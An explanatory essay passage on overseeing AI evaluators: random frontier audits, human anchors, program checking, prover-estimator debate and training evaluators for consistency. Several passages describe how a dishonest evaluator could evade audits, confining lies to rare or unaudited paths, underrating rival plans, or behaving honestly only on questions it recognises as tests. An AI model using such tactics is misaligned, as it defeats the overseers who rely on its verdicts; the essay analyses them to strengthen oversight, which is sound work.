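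The rules of a plan tree leave far too many ways to pass for a few known answers to pick out the honest one. Each added rule can remove some ways of answering falsely, and a few known answers could be enough if only a few isolated ways to pass remained. But in the five-level tree with 32 frontier nodes, the overseer would need an anchor at every frontier node to be certain of the root. Anchoring a random sample of them gives a weaker but still useful guarantee.

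### Auditing the frontier at random

Suppose that verdicts lie between 0 and 1, the branch probabilities are correct and there are no gaps. The root's error is then

e(root) = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₘeₘ

where eᵢ is the error at frontier node i and wᵢ is the chance that the plan reaches that node. No single error can exceed 1. If the root is 0.3 too high, the nodes with inflated verdicts must therefore have a combined probability of at least 0.3. An auditor who draws a frontier node according to these probabilities has at least a 30% chance of hitting one of them. The chance that ten such audits all miss is at most 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so they find a false verdict at least 97% of the time.

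Auditors may overlook small errors. If they miss every error below 0.1, the evaluator can inflate the whole frontier by almost that much for free and needs fewer large lies. Let w be the combined probability of the nodes that are at least 0.1 too high. Then

0.3 ≤ w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.1

so w is at least 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Ten audits now find a false verdict at least 1 − 0.778¹⁰ of the time, which is about 92%.

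The same reasoning gives a limit on the root's error after a series of audits that find nothing. The audits would have caught any error larger than the one in the table at least 95% of the time.

| Audits that found no error | Limit on the root's error | Limit if auditors miss errors below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

A lie confined to a path that the plan takes once in 1,000 times is much harder to find. Ten random audits have about a 1% chance of catching it, and about 3,000 are needed for a 95% chance. The lie can add only 0.001 to the root's verdict, which hardly matters if all failures are equally bad. But if that path ends with the loss of every record and the other failures lose only one, the hospital should audit that path deliberately as well as sampling at random.

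The overseer has to sample nodes in proportion to how likely the plan is to reach them. Suppose a frontier has 1,000 nodes and the evaluator lies about one that the plan reaches 30% of the time. If the overseer gives every node the same chance, ten draws will find the lie only about 1% of the time. The evaluator must also give all its verdicts before the overseer draws the sample, or it can confine its lies to nodes the overseer won't check.

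Nodes that nobody can audit have the same effect. If they make up 40% of the frontier by probability, the root can be 0.4 too high with no risk of discovery. Rival plans also need audits, because an evaluator can steer the hospital's choice by underrating them.

### Where anchors come from

The rules of a game determine the result once it is finished, and chess tablebases give the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. Where a tree ends in such positions, it needs no evaluator. This made it easy to expose the early trick that got KataGo to pass in a losing position.

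In other fields, the overseer can sometimes carry out a step or simulate it. But a frontier verdict is usually a probability, which a single run can't confirm or refute. If an evaluator gives 0.8 and the truth is 0.1, ten runs are enough to expose the error, because three or fewer successes will occur about 99% of the time if the truth is 0.1 and less than 0.1% of the time if it is 0.8. Telling 0.9 from 0.8 takes a hundred runs or more, so audits by simulation will often miss small errors. The tree is useful when only the later situations are easy to test. If the hospital could easily simulate the entire move, it could skip the tree, run the plan from the start a few hundred times and count the successes.

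Known answers can also come from forecasts that have since come true or failed. A single outcome proves little, but if only 40 of a hundred forecasts of 0.8 come true, that is strong evidence of a problem. These results often arrive too late for the decision at hand, so the hospital might use similar moves that recently ended at other hospitals. The evaluator must not already know the results. It also must not be able to tell test questions from live ones, or it could be honest only on the tests.

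People can also judge small cases directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another looks for faults. The reviewing system claims that a function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to one library call, and then to whether the working system runs the library version that the documentation describes. A person can check the version number in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

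### When people are the anchor

A person who knows the evaluator's verdict may be a poor judge of it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first gave a probability unaided. They then saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that such answers were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online.

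GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, the participants were right on about 74%, so they would have done as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, although it rose more when the answer was right. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken that as support.

Half of the participants also received a list of points to research that GPT-4 had written, but the list brought no overall benefit. On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. An evaluator should therefore not choose which facts its auditors look at.

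Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but everyone in the main comparison saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the answer from the effect of the questions' difficulty. Experts might also do better than these participants.

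If auditors recognise only half of the false verdicts they examine, ten audits expose a root error of 0.3 about 80% of the time instead of 97%. More audits can make up for random oversights, but not for falsehoods that fool every auditor. A reporter that outputs what people would believe, as in the example of the diamond and the vault, produces such falsehoods. Physical tests are therefore safer anchors than opinions. Where the hospital has to rely on opinions, its auditors should write down their own verdict before they see the evaluator's.

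An earlier and longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes another experiment, in which 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 freely before answering. They were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. People who had first read the model's arguments for both answers did better on questions that the model got wrong, though this analysis was exploratory.

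In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model's answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, they had drawn out contradictions or combined information from different questions. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver or a model whose false beliefs are consistent with each other.

They also reexamined the transcripts of Bowman and colleagues' study of people with an unreliable assistant. On the specialist questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. The questions about stories showed no such pattern. Participants may have answered the specialist questions they knew and trusted the assistant on the rest. This possibility makes the specialist results weaker evidence that questioning a model exposes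 its errors.

### Certifying a large answer from small ones

In some areas of mathematics, known answers to one kind of trivially easy question can support an answer that nobody could work out by hand. Computer scientists study such cases as *program checking*, which goes back to *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989). Mori and Itoh, in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, describe it as a response to the difficulty of proving that a program is correct.

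A checker queries a program whose answers may be wrong. According to *Lecture 16* (Christiano, 2009), notes from a complexity theory course, a function is checkable if the checker always either concludes, with high probability, that the program's answer to a given question is right, or finds a short proof that the program is wrong on some question.

The example in the notes is the *permanent*, a number computed from a square table of numbers, or matrix. For a 2×2 matrix, it is the sum of the two diagonal products. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has the permanent 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Larger matrices have a linking rule. For each number in the top row, delete its row and column, find the permanent of the smaller matrix that is left, and multiply it by the number. The sum of these products is the permanent of the whole matrix. For the matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9),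 this gives

1 × 93 + 2 × 78 + 3 × 67 = 450

Expanding a 20×20 matrix this way produces more than 10¹⁸ terms, so the checker can't expand the whole tree. Checking only the linking rule isn't enough. A program that always returns twice the correct permanent obeys the rule at every size, because doubling the smaller permanents doubles their sum. To catch this error, the checker also has to test the program on 1×1 matrices, whose permanent is their single entry.

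The checker works upwards from the smallest matrices. Once it has established that the program is right on nearly all matrices of one size, it draws random matrices of the next size and compares the program's answer for each with the answer the linking rule gives. If the two keep agreeing, the program is right on nearly all matrices of that size too.

Answers that are correct for nearly all matrices could still be false for one particular matrix, so the checker avoids asking about that matrix directly. Suppose it wants the permanent of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). It draws a random matrix, say with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and adds it to the original once, twice and three times. It then asks for the permanents of the three results, which are 18, 28 and 40. These values must fit a quadratic, because each term of a 2×2 permanent multiplies two entries. The differences between successive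 values of a quadratic change by a constant amount. Here they are 10 and 12, so the difference before them must be 8, and the permanent with nothing added is 18 − 8 = 10.

The checker does this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, which makes each altered matrix equally likely to be any matrix of its size. The checker needs n + 1 such answers for an n×n matrix. If the program is wrong on a small enough share of matrices, all these answers will probably be right, and repeating the procedure with new random matrices makes a mistake very unlikely. To corrupt the result, the program would have to be wrong on a large share of all matrices, and the random tests would catch that.

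Christiano gives the general theorem, from 1990, that a function is checkable if smaller cases determine each large case and random cases determine each particular case. Plan trees have the first property but not the second. Nobody can work out the hospital's chance of success from the chances of randomly drawn plans, so a lie about a rare path can stay confined to that path.

The program must also give a fixed answer to each question, because one that adjusts its answers to earlier questions might fool the checker. The notes describe a stricter test for programs that do this. The program must state a formula that gives the permanents of all matrices along a curve passing through the smaller ones, and the checker then tests the formula at a random point. A false formula agrees with the true one at only a few points, so a false answer about any of the smaller matrices almost always leads to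 another at the random point. The false answers continue down to a 1×1 matrix, where the checker knows the answer.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

For plans, an overseer might instead use an opponent to find a rare lie. In *debate*, two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides between them. In the recursive form, one debater splits its claim into subclaims, and the other picks one to challenge as false. They repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check, as in the code review that ended with a version number. The judge needs only one anchor per debate, and an opponent that has found the lie will lead the judge to it, even if it is on only one path in 1,000.

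This fails if the opponent knows that the argument is false but doesn't know where the error is. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it emerged naturally in experiments.

Their main example is a large number x that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor of x. If the opponent challenges an interval, the debater divides it into ten smaller ones, and so on. Both sides can run a fast test that shows x is not prime, so they know that one of the claims is false. But no known method quickly finds the factors of such a large number, a difficulty that widely used encryption relies on, so the opponent can only guess which claim is false. With three rounds of ten subclaims each,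 it would reach the flaw in about one in 1,000 debates.

The audit calculation offers no protection here. In a weighted average, a lie on one path in 1,000 adds at most 0.001 to the root's value, but in an argument whose steps must all hold, one false step in 1,000 makes the conclusion false. Likewise, one bad step makes a plan fail if all its steps must succeed. In a tree of such a plan, the bad step has a false branch probability, and the audit calculation assumes that branch probabilities are correct.

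One earlier remedy, also by Brown-Cohen and others, required the debater to write out its complete argument in a form that people can judge. An honest debater can then win efficiently, but in the code review it has to document every part of the program, whereas recursive debate examines only the disputed part.

### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

*Prover-estimator debate* changes the opponent's task from finding the false subclaim to assigning probabilities. The prover answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims. The prover then picks the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

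The prover earns most of its reward by finding inconsistencies in the estimator's probabilities. In each round, it says whether the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim was too low, too high or about right. Its reward is

size × direction × (answer implied by the subclaims − earlier probability)

where the direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The bracket is, on average, the consistency gap with its sign reversed. If the estimator gave a claim 0.9 and its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 0.6, a prover that said "too high" gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by the size for that round. The estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the implied answer, so the chain of comparisons ends at an anchor.

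In the large-number example, the estimator runs the fast test and gives "x is prime" a probability of 0. When the prover presents its ten intervals, the estimator estimates that exactly one contains a factor, with each equally likely to be the one. Each interval then has a 0.9 chance of containing no factor, but the chance that all ten contain none is still 0, so there is no gap.

The prover now has to pick an interval and say whether the 0.9 is too high or too low. Suppose it picks one at random and says "too low", and the judge can check the interval directly. The prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten, which averages zero. So it can't profit from hiding the factor, even though the estimator never finds it.

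### Stability and the corrected theorem

An estimator could use the same tactic against a true argument by casting a little doubt on each of many subclaims. The protocol therefore supports true arguments only if small doubts don't add up to a large one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this *ρ-stability* (ρ is the Greek letter rho). Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors fall together. The argument is ρ-stable if

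chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A conclusion that is true only if all ten of its subclaims are true has ρ = 10. If exactly one subclaim, chosen at random, is wrong each time, each subclaim is wrong only 10% of the time but the conclusion is always wrong. Suppose instead that 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. At least 100 of the 400 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If a random 100 of the 400 were wrong each time, the conclusion would always be wrong and each favourable study would be wrong a quarter of the time, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 with 6,000 studies in the same proportions.

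The July 2026 version of the work corrects an error in its main theorem. An earlier version had defined stability through the conditional probabilities of subclaims. The new definition limits the change in each subclaim's overall, or marginal, probability. The corrected theorem has two parts, in which d measures the depth of the debate:

- **Honest prover.** If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, it can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, however powerful.
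- **Dishonest prover.** For every strategy of the prover, there is an estimator, not too much larger than the prover, that holds the prover's average payoff to its share of correct answers times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small margin η (eta). This holds even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated.

With ρ at 2 and d at 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/16, or 0.0625. A prover that is right on 80% of questions earns at most 0.05 plus the margin, so the payoffs separate the two if the margin is below 0.0125. With ρ at 4, the 0.0625 and 0.05 shrink to about 0.0039 and 0.0031. The margin then has to be 16 times smaller, which makes the limit on the estimator's size 256 times larger, because that limit grows with 1/η². The size also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. Ten subclaims would give a factor of about a billion, so q has to stay small.

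 With two subclaims, that factor (2 to the power of 3q) is only 64.

The honest prover's guarantee depends on rewards that grow by a factor of ρ each round. An estimator that gives consistent false answers incurs no penalty at first, but it must eventually either switch to true answers, which creates a gap between its earlier and later answers, or be checked against the human judgement in the last round. An honest prover then gains more than it lost in all the earlier rounds. Without stability, the estimator could avoid a large penalty by turning one large error about a claim into ten small errors about its subclaims, so that no single gap was large.

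If no stable argument is available, the protocol may reject a true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The hospital's plan could be such a case. If it has 256 steps that must all succeed, the prover can split them in half eight times, with ρ at 2 each time. Getting useful evidence for training then takes on the order of 2⁸ = 256 debates, so the protocol saves little work compared with checking each step. A plan with backups and repeated tests depends less on any one step and suits the protocol better.

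The theorem concerns averages over many questions and doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. A related result applies if training reaches an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. With the tolerance set to 0.01, the prover then answers more than 95% of questions correctly. But when ρ is 2 and d is 3, this requires that the prover's ability to answer every subclaim and the stability of its arguments each fail on no more than about six questions in 10,000.

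The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one, because its procedure needs the correct answer at every step. Training would have to find the estimator another way. The work includes no experiments with language models.

The guarantee also depends on the judge answering correctly in the last round, which the freelancers' results give some reason to doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem, as well as the possibility that debaters hide information in their subclaims. For mathematical subclaims, which often depend on every step being exactly right, they suggest requiring proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

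## Training an evaluator to be consistent

Prover-estimator debate trains the estimator to be consistent by penalising it when its probabilities conflict. When consistency is used as a test, an inconsistency shows that at least one verdict is wrong. Developers could also train any evaluator to be consistent, but training can remove an inconsistency either by correcting the wrong verdict or by making a right one wrong.

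### Two ways to close a gap

Suppose the hospital's team always repairs the entries after a corrupted trial copy. "Corrupted copy" and "repair under way" should then get the same verdict. The evaluator makes one mistake, rating the corrupted copy at 0.20 instead of 0.70. The table compares two ways of training the evaluator.

| Situation | True value | Verdict before training | After direct minimisation | After two rounds of iterative fitting |
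|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Clean copy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Corrupted copy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Repair under way | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

*Direct minimisation* adjusts every verdict to reduce the sum of the squared gaps. In the fourth column, this has brought every gap to zero but left all four verdicts wrong. *Iterative fitting* copies the current verdicts, moves each parent's verdict towards the value implied by its children's copied verdicts, then repeats with a new copy. In the first round, the verdict on the corrupted branch rises to 0.70, but the verdict on the plan falls to 0.80 because the copy still has the corrupted branch at 0.20. In the second round, the verdict on the plan returns to 0.90.

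The two methods differ only in which verdicts can move. With Ū for the fixed copy, they minimise

direct minimisation: (U(s) − [r + γU(s′)])²

iterative fitting: (U(s) − [r + γŪ(s′)])²

Iterative fitting passes information only from later situations to earlier ones. This helps if the later verdicts are better, but it also passes on their errors. If the evaluator had rated the repair at 0.95, the plan would have ended up at 0.95 too.

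Direct minimisation has another problem at chance nodes when the training data contains only one outcome at a time. Suppose the evaluator correctly rates the plan at 0.90, the clean copy at 0.95 and the corrupted copy at 0.70. The parent's rating minus the child's is −0.05 in 80% of runs and 0.20 in the other 20%, so the average squared difference is 0.01. If the evaluator rated everything 0.7, the average would be zero. Training on single outcomes therefore pushes the children's verdicts together even when they should differ. Researchers call this the double sampling problem, because an unbiased estimate of the squared gap needs two independent outcomes from the same situation. Iterative fitting avoids it because the parent's verdict settles at the average of the fixed targets.

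### Smaller gaps with larger errors

Fujimoto and colleagues compared the two methods on five simulated robots. Each robot had a fixed, expert way of moving, and the task was to learn the value of moving that way. They trained some value functions on a million steps of expert movement and others on steps from noisier versions of it. At the lowest noise level, the robot took a random action 10% of the time, and small disturbances were added to its actions. The simulators are deterministic, so double sampling can't explain the results.

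Each cell gives the average squared gap, followed by the average value error as a share of the average true value.

| Robot | Direct, expert data | Iterative, expert data | Direct, noisy data | Iterative, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 / 0.03 | 38.96 / 0.03 | 2.02 / 0.36 | 1,375.71 / 0.13 |
| Hopper | 0.17 / 0.08 | 0.09 / 0.01 | 3.50 / 0.47 | 17.56 / 0.03 |
| Walker2d | under 0.01 / under 0.01 | 0.05 / under 0.01 | 2.10 / 0.37 | 88.75 / 0.04 |
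| Ant | 2.54 / 0.16 | 37.95 / 0.11 | 5.36 / 0.81 | 838.39 / 0.11 |
| Humanoid | 1.11 / 0.06 | 45.58 / 0.02 | 0.53 / 0.69 | 137.83 / 0.03 |

With expert data, direct minimisation produced a smaller gap than iterative fitting on four of the five robots, but its error was larger on three and about the same on the other two. With noisy data, its gap was 5 to 680 times smaller across the five robots, and its error was about 3 to 23 times larger.

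The noisy data lacks some of the steps that the expert would take next, so the evaluator has to estimate the value of situations it hasn't trained on. Direct minimisation can change those estimates to fit the value of the parent situation, but iterative fitting can't, so it benefits whenever the estimates are reasonably good. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a round of fitting reduces the largest error in the data if the discounted errors in the targets are all smaller than that error.

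The gap alone can mislead, because a smaller gap can come with a larger value error. For Humanoid, moving from expert data to the noisiest data cut the gap under direct minimisation from 1.11 to 0.07, while the value error rose from 0.06 to 0.63. Iterative fitting has an advantage as a training procedure, but Fujimoto and colleagues found that the quantity it minimises tracked value error no more closely than the gap did.

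### Whether consistency spreads to other rules

Developers can train on only a limited number of rules, so it matters whether an evaluator that becomes more consistent on one rule also becomes more consistent on the others. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested this by changing the prompt as a substitute for training, since prompting takes less compute. They used the prompt to answer each question together with its opposite, and another that told the model to reword the question in a standard form and answer that version. The table gives the share of serious violations, those above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A.

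| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, opposite question | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, standard wording | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5, opposite question | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, standard wording | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

The opposite-question prompt clearly reduced GPT-4's negation violations, from 19 to 5 out of 175. GPT-4's paraphrase violations rose from 13 to 18 out of 104 and its Bayes violations from 30 to 35 out of 51, but chance could easily produce increases of that size, and GPT-3.5's Bayes violations fell. The experiment, which used two models that are now long out of date, therefore gives no sign of a general gain in consistency, but it doesn't establish a trade-off between rules either.

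Paleka and colleagues' corrected forecasts also didn't reliably become more consistent under rules other than those used to correct them. Neither experiment changed the model, so training might improve consistency more broadly than prompts or adjustments do.

### A reward model trained on successive steps

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, trained a process reward model to score the steps of maths solutions. Such models often give neighbouring steps scores that bear little relation to one another. Zhang and colleagues used temporal difference learning, which repeatedly moves each step's score towards a target made up of the rewards for the next few steps and the score of the situation after them. They tried looking one, two and three steps ahead.

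Within single solutions, the average absolute difference between the scores of successive steps was 0.174 for the evaluator trained for consistency, 38% lower than the 0.281 for an ordinary process reward model. Smoother scores aren't necessarily better, though. An evaluator that always answers 0.7 is perfectly smooth, but the true chance of a correct answer should drop sharply when a solution goes wrong.

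In the accuracy test, the reward model had to pick the best of many candidate solutions. On 500 competition problems with 1,024 candidates each, the one-step version picked a correct solution 58.4% of the time, compared with 56.2% for both the ordinary model and the two-step version, and 56.8% for the three-step version. In a second set-up, the new method was 1.2 points worse than the ordinary model with 128 candidates and 0.8 points better with 1,024. On easier school problems, it scored 73.2% and the ordinary model 71.3%. These gains are small, and two points on 500 problems is about ten answers.

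The method relies on known answers throughout. The training data marks each step as correct or incorrect, and the last step of a solution gets its target from a label instead of a later score. A correct step gets a reward between 1 and 2, and an incorrect one between −10 and 0, depending on its length. The method then limits every target to between 0 and 1. If the code follows the published formulas, a correct step in the one-step version always has a target of 1, whatever the next score is. The next score can affect the target only for incorrect steps with a penalty below 1. The labels therefore largely determine the targets, so the results provide little evidence about training on consistency alone.

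Zhang and colleagues also used the reward model to train eight language models by reinforcement learning. The reward was 20% the reward model's score and 80% a direct check of the final answer. The models' average scores on five maths benchmarks were 0.1 to 6.5 points higher than with the answer check alone. In runs that apparently used only the reward model's score, seven of the eight models did worse than with the answer check alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, averaged 31.5% before this training, 27.5% after training with the reward model alone, 44.9% with the answer check alone and 47.6% with both.

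### Training on mutual coherence

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to do without correct answers. Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, has a pretrained language model label a set of statements as true or false and then trains the model on its own labels. It searches for a set of labels D with a high score on

α × (mutual predictability of D) − (number of contradictions in D)

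Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and the number α sets how much this counts in the score. The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, repairing any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled true. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck.

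The method scored nearly as well as training on correct labels, with 77.0% against 78.1% on checking maths solutions and 90.9% against 92.0% on common misconceptions. On judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, it scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for labels from paid annotators. It also scored about 80% on telling whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, compared with 60% for people.

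Wen and colleagues then used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, its scores matched those of an assistant trained with human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they don't directly measure correctness.

The method failed when the right answer depended on a criterion that nothing would lead the model to use. When Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better, it did no better than chance. Without the penalty for contradictions, the labels for the helpfulness task almost always became identical, like the verdicts of the evaluator that rates everything 0.7.

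Other researchers, including one of Wen's co-authors, have since questioned how much of the success came from coherence. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that just showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. A simple method that fed the model's own predictions back to it as examples and removed contradictions closed 83% to 100% of it. They also found that the misconceptions test leaked information about the true labels, because its consistency rule required answers with the same true label to get the same predicted label.

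Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original results on two of the tasks, even with settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed. On the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires correct labels, which the method is supposed to work without. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels gained around 10 points, while their simpler methods gained less or fell to nearly chance accuracy. They didn't test the original method at that size.

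These datasets may also have been unusually favourable, because truth was the most prominent difference between the statements. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested related methods, though not Wen and colleagues' own, in cases where truth was less prominent. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. For the hospital, the more prominent feature could be whether the staff would notice a loss.

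The methods also did poorly when failures were rare. Canavan and colleagues had them rank sequences of computer commands by safety, after training on sequences that were 99% or 100% safe. Only one method scored above 0.75, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. It had trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, an easy task with known answers, and reached 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a small one. That method was also among those that confused truth with political leaning, so including a few easy questions with known answers doesn't reliably lead a model to the truth on other questions.

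Training on coherence without labels still uses some outside information. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls the whole process semi-supervised because it relies on what the model learned in pretraining. That would explain why the method can recover ideas such as mathematical correctness but not a private taste in poems. It also means that widespread human mistakes could be mistaken for truths, since they may be just as coherent in the model's training text.

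### Checks to keep out of training

Once a developer trains an evaluator on a rule, passing that rule is weaker evidence that its verdicts are right, so the overseer should keep a different rule out of training. Holding out new questions under the same rule isn't enough, because an evaluator that has learned to satisfy the rule will probably satisfy it on those too. The held-out rule also shouldn't follow from the trained ones. For example, comparing the root with level 20 adds nothing if training has already closed every gap from one level to the next between them. After training on chance nodes and forced steps, the product rule is a better choice because it catches an evaluator that always gives the same verdict.

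Anchors are the most valuable checks to hold out, because they measure value error directly. The hospital could train on some of its rehearsals and test on the rest, but it should split them by type of failure, for example using misread fields in training and incomplete backups only in tests. A random split would put both types in both training and tests, and the evaluator might do well only on the types of failure it had trained on, as KataGo's retrained versions did with rings.

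A held-out check also loses value if developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose a bad evaluator has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developers train 20 bad versions and keep any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. They should test the final version with a check they didn't use to choose it.

The overseer can test whether a check still works by comparing it with the held-out anchors during training. If the gaps keep shrinking while the errors at the anchors stay level or grow, smaller gaps no longer indicate better verdicts. This comparison needs a fair number of anchors. With 400 independent test runs, the success rate has a standard error of at most 0.025, so an average overestimate of 0.10 would be clear. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in that average, so the overseer should also look at the Brier score.

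Counting how many known errors the check catches also helps. Suppose the evaluator is wrong at 100 anchors before training, and the check flags 60 of them. After training, it is wrong at 40, and the check flags four. The evaluator has improved, but the check now catches one error in ten instead of six in ten, because training removed mainly the errors that the check could find.

Without anchors, the overseer might not notice this change. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method with no correct answers to test it against may fail unnoticed until it causes serious harm. They recommend testing such methods on datasets that have known answers and share the difficulties of the real task. For the hospital, these could be past database moves in which records went missing and nobody noticed for months.
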